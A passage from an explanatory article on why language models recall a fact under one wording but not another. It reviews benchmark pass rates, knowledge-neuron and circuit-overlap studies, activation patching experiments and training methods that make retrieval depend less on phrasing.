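|---|---|---|
| Article's wording passes | 1,700 | 100 |
| Article's wording fails | 100 | 100 |

With each phrasing, 1,800 facts pass, or 90%, so the totals are the same. But 200 facts pass with only one of the two phrasings, and these differences cancel out in the totals. Only 85% of the facts pass with both. Faghih and colleagues found this kind of cancellation when they compared accuracy with changes in individual answers.

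With about 2,150 facts and such a strict correction, the tests would probably also miss a difference of two percentage points between the totals in any one comparison. The pass threshold hides further changes, because a question passes whether five or all eight of its sampled answers are right. If rewording lowers the chance of a right answer from 95% to 70%, the question still passes about 80% of the time.

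The two phrasings are also fairly similar. Both versions of the direct question about Paterson mention the bassist and two bands, Love and Money and Friends Again, and differ mainly in the surrounding words. The result shows that conversational English was not noticeably harder overall than the article's wording. To find out how often phrasing decides whether a model recalls a fact, a tester would have to count the facts that pass with one version and fail with the other.

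## Looking inside the model for different retrieval routes

When a model states a fact in one context but not in another, its answers alone do not show what went wrong. If the model's weights are public, researchers can trace how each wording leads to an answer and alter the computation partway through.

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones, and a neural network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. The *retrieval route* of a wording is the set of components and steps that lead from that wording to an answer. Retrieval is unstable if the model's weights hold the fact but only some wordings lead to it.

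| | Fact stored, retrieval unstable | Fact missing |
|---|---|---|
| Components behind failing and successful wordings | They differ, or the same ones respond more weakly | No wording succeeds, except by a lucky guess |
| Restoring the internal state of a successful wording | The answer returns | The answer does not return |

Comparing which components the model uses for two wordings gives only correlational evidence, because different words will produce differences somewhere inside the model even if it reaches the fact in the same way. Causal evidence comes from *activation patching*, in which the researcher records a hidden state while the model processes a successful wording, inserts it while the model processes a failing one, and checks the answer. If the inserted state already contains the answer, the test would seem to recover a fact that the model never looked up for the failing wording.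 Taking the state from a question about a different fact avoids this problem.

### Neurons that change with the wording

An influential theory holds that a fact is stored in a few MLP neurons, called knowledge neurons. If so, every wording of the fact should depend on the same neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction on three models using ParaRel's templates.

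The standard way to find such neurons, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives each neuron a score for each wording:

score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ.

Here w is the neuron's activation, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is its slope. The formula adds up the changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to w, so the total equals how much the probability would fall if the activation were set to zero. The neurons with the highest scores count as the knowledge neurons for that wording.

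Chen and colleagues then measured overlap across the wordings of a fact:

overlap = neurons found for at least two wordings / neurons found for at least one.

Suppose three wordings give the neuron sets {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {c, e, f}. Two of the six neurons, b and c, appear in more than one set, so the overlap is 0.33. Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its overlap fell below a cutoff, and repeated the analysis with three versions of the scoring method.

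| Model | Inconsistent facts, by method | Inconsistent by all three methods | Average overlap, inconsistent facts | Average overlap, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44–47% | 42% | 0.03 | 0.21–0.25 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60–61% | 55% | 0.04 | 0.20–0.21 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 82–85% | 77% | 0.03 | 0.16–0.19 |

The shares depend on the cutoff. A second cutoff, which an algorithm chose from the data, gave 53%, 70% and 70% for agreement among all three methods. The last two columns are more informative than the shares, because even the "consistent" facts reuse no more than a quarter of their neurons. Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant difference in overlap between the two groups, but a difference was guaranteed because they had sorted the facts by overlap.

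The overlap score also rises with the number of wordings. If each neuron in a pool had an independent 30% chance of appearing for each wording, the expected overlap would be about 0.18 with two wordings and 0.79 with eight. Some of ParaRel's relations have many more templates than others, so scores are hard to compare across relations. The agreement between methods does not rule out noise, since all three are variants of the same calculation and could have the same errors.

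### What happens when researchers alter the neurons

Chen and colleagues also gathered causal evidence by setting the weights of selected neurons to zero and checking whether the model lost the answer. The table shows their results for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b. Higher scores are better in the first three numeric columns. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Neurons erased | Erasure on the original wording | Erasure on other wordings | Unrelated answers preserved | Rise in perplexity |
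|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found with the original wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found with any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with high scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording left the answers to other wordings almost unchanged. For consistent facts, the same operation scored 0.28 on the original wording and 0.30 on the others. Erasing every neuron found with any wording affected the answers to the other wordings, but also seriously damaged the rest of the model.

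The bottom row comes from an editing method that favours neurons whose scores are high on average and vary little between wordings. Chen and colleagues present the result as support for their view that neurons belong to queries and not to facts. However, this selection did little damage elsewhere and removed the answer from other wordings about three quarters as well as erasing everything did, even for facts in the inconsistent group. The routes for different wordings therefore seem to differ in many neurons but share some that matter.

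When Chen and colleagues suppressed the positions with the highest attention scores for a wording, the neurons tied to that wording became less active and the probability of the right answer fell. Neurons tied to other wordings and randomly chosen neurons hardly changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that attention selects which neurons a query uses. Suppression shows that the neurons depend on attention, but it only tests disrupting a route that already works. Strengthening the same attention scores had a much smaller effect on the answer's probability, and the experiment did not measure how many wrong answers it corrected.

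### Do these neurons hold facts or phrasing?

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They used sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", in which the model has to choose the determiner that agrees with the noun. In BERT, one neuron had high scores for "this" and "that", and another had high scores for "these" and "those". Suppressing either neuron changed the probabilities of singular and plural words. By the usual standard, BERT has "knowledge neurons" for grammatical number, which is not a fact about the world.

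Niu and colleagues also found that the neurons identified with facts responded to superficial cues, such as which words often occur together. Suppressing or boosting these neurons shifted probabilities but seldom changed the model's top answer. A more elaborate editing method, ROME, did change answers, but the changes didn't carry over as a change in knowledge should. An edit that changes Canada's capital to Rome, for instance, should also lead the model to identify Rome as the capital of Canada. An edit about what a dentist does for a "toothache" should apply equally to "tooth pain". ROME did poorly on both tests. They conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

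If they are right, low overlap between wordings is unsurprising. "[X] was born in" and "[X] is native to" are different patterns, so different neurons will respond to them whether or not the model knows where X was born. In that case, Chen and colleagues' 77% is not evidence that a model stores the same fact in several places. The objection is a weaker challenge to the idea of unstable retrieval, because retrieving a fact can still depend on neurons that respond to phrasing, and rewording could then interrupt it.

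### How much overlap to expect from noise

Besides neurons, a route includes connections between attention heads and MLPs. *Circuit* studies look for the connections that matter for a task. They typically compare a normal input with a corrupted one, estimate how much each connection contributes to the difference in output, and keep the highest-scoring connections. They then measure the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections found in both, divided by the number found in at least one.

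Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, found signs of a shared core of connections. They had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. For one randomly chosen sentence, they traced circuits of 500 connections from that sentence and from others in the dataset. All the circuits shared 66 connections, whereas two random sets of 500 from the model's 32,491 connections would share about eight. However, random sets are a weak baseline, because the tracing method may favour some connections whatever the input. The other sentences are also separate items that exercise the same skill, although Wu and Barez call them paraphrases. The task involves no stored fact, because the right name is in the sentence.

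Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, got a different result on subject–verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely between the two. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single circuit for a whole task may be impossible to find, because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

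Some disagreement between circuits comes from the measurement. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that drawing a new sample from the same data can change the circuit considerably. Part of this instability comes from fast approximations, but the exact causal effect of a connection also varied widely across inputs. A 40% overlap between the circuits for two wordings therefore means little without knowing how much two circuits for the *same* wording overlap.

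A split-half baseline provides that number. The researcher divides the data for one wording into two halves, traces a circuit on each, and measures how much the two circuits overlap. Suppose they overlap by 50%. If the circuits for two different wordings overlap by only 15%, that is a sign that the wordings use different routes, but an overlap of 48% is not.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used this baseline on models that grade text in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. When they paraphrased the grading instructions, the new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Only renaming the prompt's field labels noticeably reduced the overlap. Chen and colleagues have no such baseline for their neuron scores, so it is unclear how much of the low overlap they found would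 appear without rewording.

Changing the form of the answer had a larger effect. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues traced both formats to a shared set of components in the middle and late layers, followed by separate branches that produce the rating or the label. To test this causally, they copied the shared components' activations from a prompt that called for the top rating into one that would normally produce a negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this turned the label positive in at least 99% of cases on three of the main tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it worked in 97% of cases on one task and in at most about 5% on the other four. The causal evidence for a shared core is strong in one model and patchy in the rest. The copied activations also carried the favourable judgment, and the experiment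 tested judgments about text rather than recall of facts.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports a similar failure at the output stage for factual questions in languages other than English. The model often forms the right answer in English around layer 21 but then fails to convert it into the language of the question. It scored 56.1% when asked directly to translate the answers, but 21.3% when asked for the facts.

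### The same route with a weaker signal

A wording may also fail because it activates the right components too weakly. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it, using 17 simple tasks, including naming a country's capital and a product's maker. This is a larger change than rewording a question.

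They looked for attention heads whose output, when translated into words, names the task. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced words like "cities" for capitals and "companies" for manufacturers. Among prompts the model answered correctly, the two prompting styles shared an average of 73% of a task's heads of this kind. Failing prompts activated fewer of these heads, and less strongly, but this is a correlation.

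Yang and colleagues then replaced the heads' output in failing prompts with a scaled-up version of its average over successful prompts. This repaired some of the failures, though the share varied widely between tasks. Because they averaged over many questions, the inserted signal carried information about the task in general, not a particular answer. It also caused more of the heads that retrieve answers to produce the right one.

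In one of their examples, the model could name Dodge as the maker of the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*, but sometimes answered with the film's title instead. The fact is present, but the association with the film is stronger than the request for a manufacturer. An overlap score would miss this kind of failure, because the failing and successful prompts can use the same heads to different degrees.

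### Training on statements and questions together

Training can make a route depend more or less on wording. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, invented 10,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, with the sentences always in the same order. They also wrote questions about everyone, but trained on the questions for only half. One copy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model learned all the biographies first and then the questions. Another copy learned from a shuffled mixture of the two. The table gives accuracy on questions about the other half of the people, whose facts the models had seen only in biographies.

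| Fact | Biographies first (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9 | 89.0 |
| Birth city | 47.8 | 89.4 |
| University | 21.7 | 79.4 |
| Job | 19.1 | 74.5 |
| Employer | 16.4 | 64.8 |
| Blood type | 31.3 | 51.3 |
| Average | 35.9 | 74.7 |

Both models could still complete at least 97% of the biographical facts in their original form, so forgetting does not explain the gap. The first model's accuracy is mostly lower for facts that appear later in the biography. Blood type is an exception, perhaps because there are few blood types to guess from.

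Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the start of the answer from hidden states, to see what had changed inside the models. They trained one probe on biographies and another on questions, then tested each on both. For the job attribute, the probe trained on questions transferred less well to biographies in the model trained in two stages than in the model with mixed training. This suggests that mixed training leads the model to represent a fact similarly in both formats.

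When Zhang and colleagues cut the biography down to the one relevant sentence, the transfer gap fell below ten points in both models. The gap apparently depended more on the length of the preceding text, or the fact's late position in it, than on whether the text was a statement or a question.

The researchers controlled the training method, so its effect on recall is causal. The probe results show a correlation between similar representations and better recall, but they don't show whether the similarity causes the better recall.

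### Swapping a working state into a failing wording

Jang and colleagues tested that link directly in their model of invented countries, which could complete "The capital of X is" but not "- Capital of X:". They recorded the hidden state at the last position before the answer and swapped it between wordings.

| State inserted into the failing wording | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
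| Same country, successful wording | 96.3 |
| Different country, successful wording | 95.1 |
| Question about a currency | 94.6 |
| Question about a population | 92.8 |
| Random state of the same size | 0.0 |

The reverse swap, from the failing wording into the successful one, cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Changing the state at the country's name instead had no effect.

The rows with other countries and other relations are the most important. A state recorded for a different country contains no information about X's capital, yet the model then named the right one, out of 2,000 invented capitals, 95% of the time, so the information must already have been in the weights. Unstable retrieval predicts this pattern, and this is the clearest causal demonstration of unstable retrieval so far.

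Jang and colleagues also intervened during training. While the model learned new facts from ordinary statements, they shifted the same hidden state towards the one that other wordings produce. They then tested the model without the shift. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after training with no shift and 10.0% after training with a random one. So the state in which a model learns a fact affects which wordings can later retrieve it, as the results of Zhang and colleagues suggested. In a larger Qwen model, a random shift also helped, raising accuracy from 48.2% to 72.2%, but the targeted shift raised it to 99.3%.

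This model failed because of how the prompt ended. Changing only the end of the failing prompt, from "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is", raised accuracy to 94.8%, nearly as much as the internal swap did. Across 16 wordings, average accuracy rose from 2% when only the last word matched the training sentence to 97% when the last four did. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the question made little difference. A tester without access to hidden states can vary how the wordings end, since a set of questions that all end the same way may miss a route that works.

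How far the result extends to ordinary models is uncertain. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had seen far more varied text, the failing wording already worked 60.3% of the time, and the reverse swap lowered accuracy only from 99.9% to 55.0%, so that model apparently has more than one way to retrieve a fact.

Jang and colleagues did not try the swap on facts the model had never learned. This hardly matters with 2,000 invented capitals, because a lucky guess is so unlikely. It would matter for real facts that are easy to guess, such as a person's nationality. A tester could take real facts that the model gets wrong on every wording, insert the state from a successful question about another subject, and do the same for invented subjects. If the real facts recovered much more often than the invented ones, the model probably had them stored. If they did not recover, the facts might be missing, or the route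 could have failed at an earlier step that the swap does not repair.
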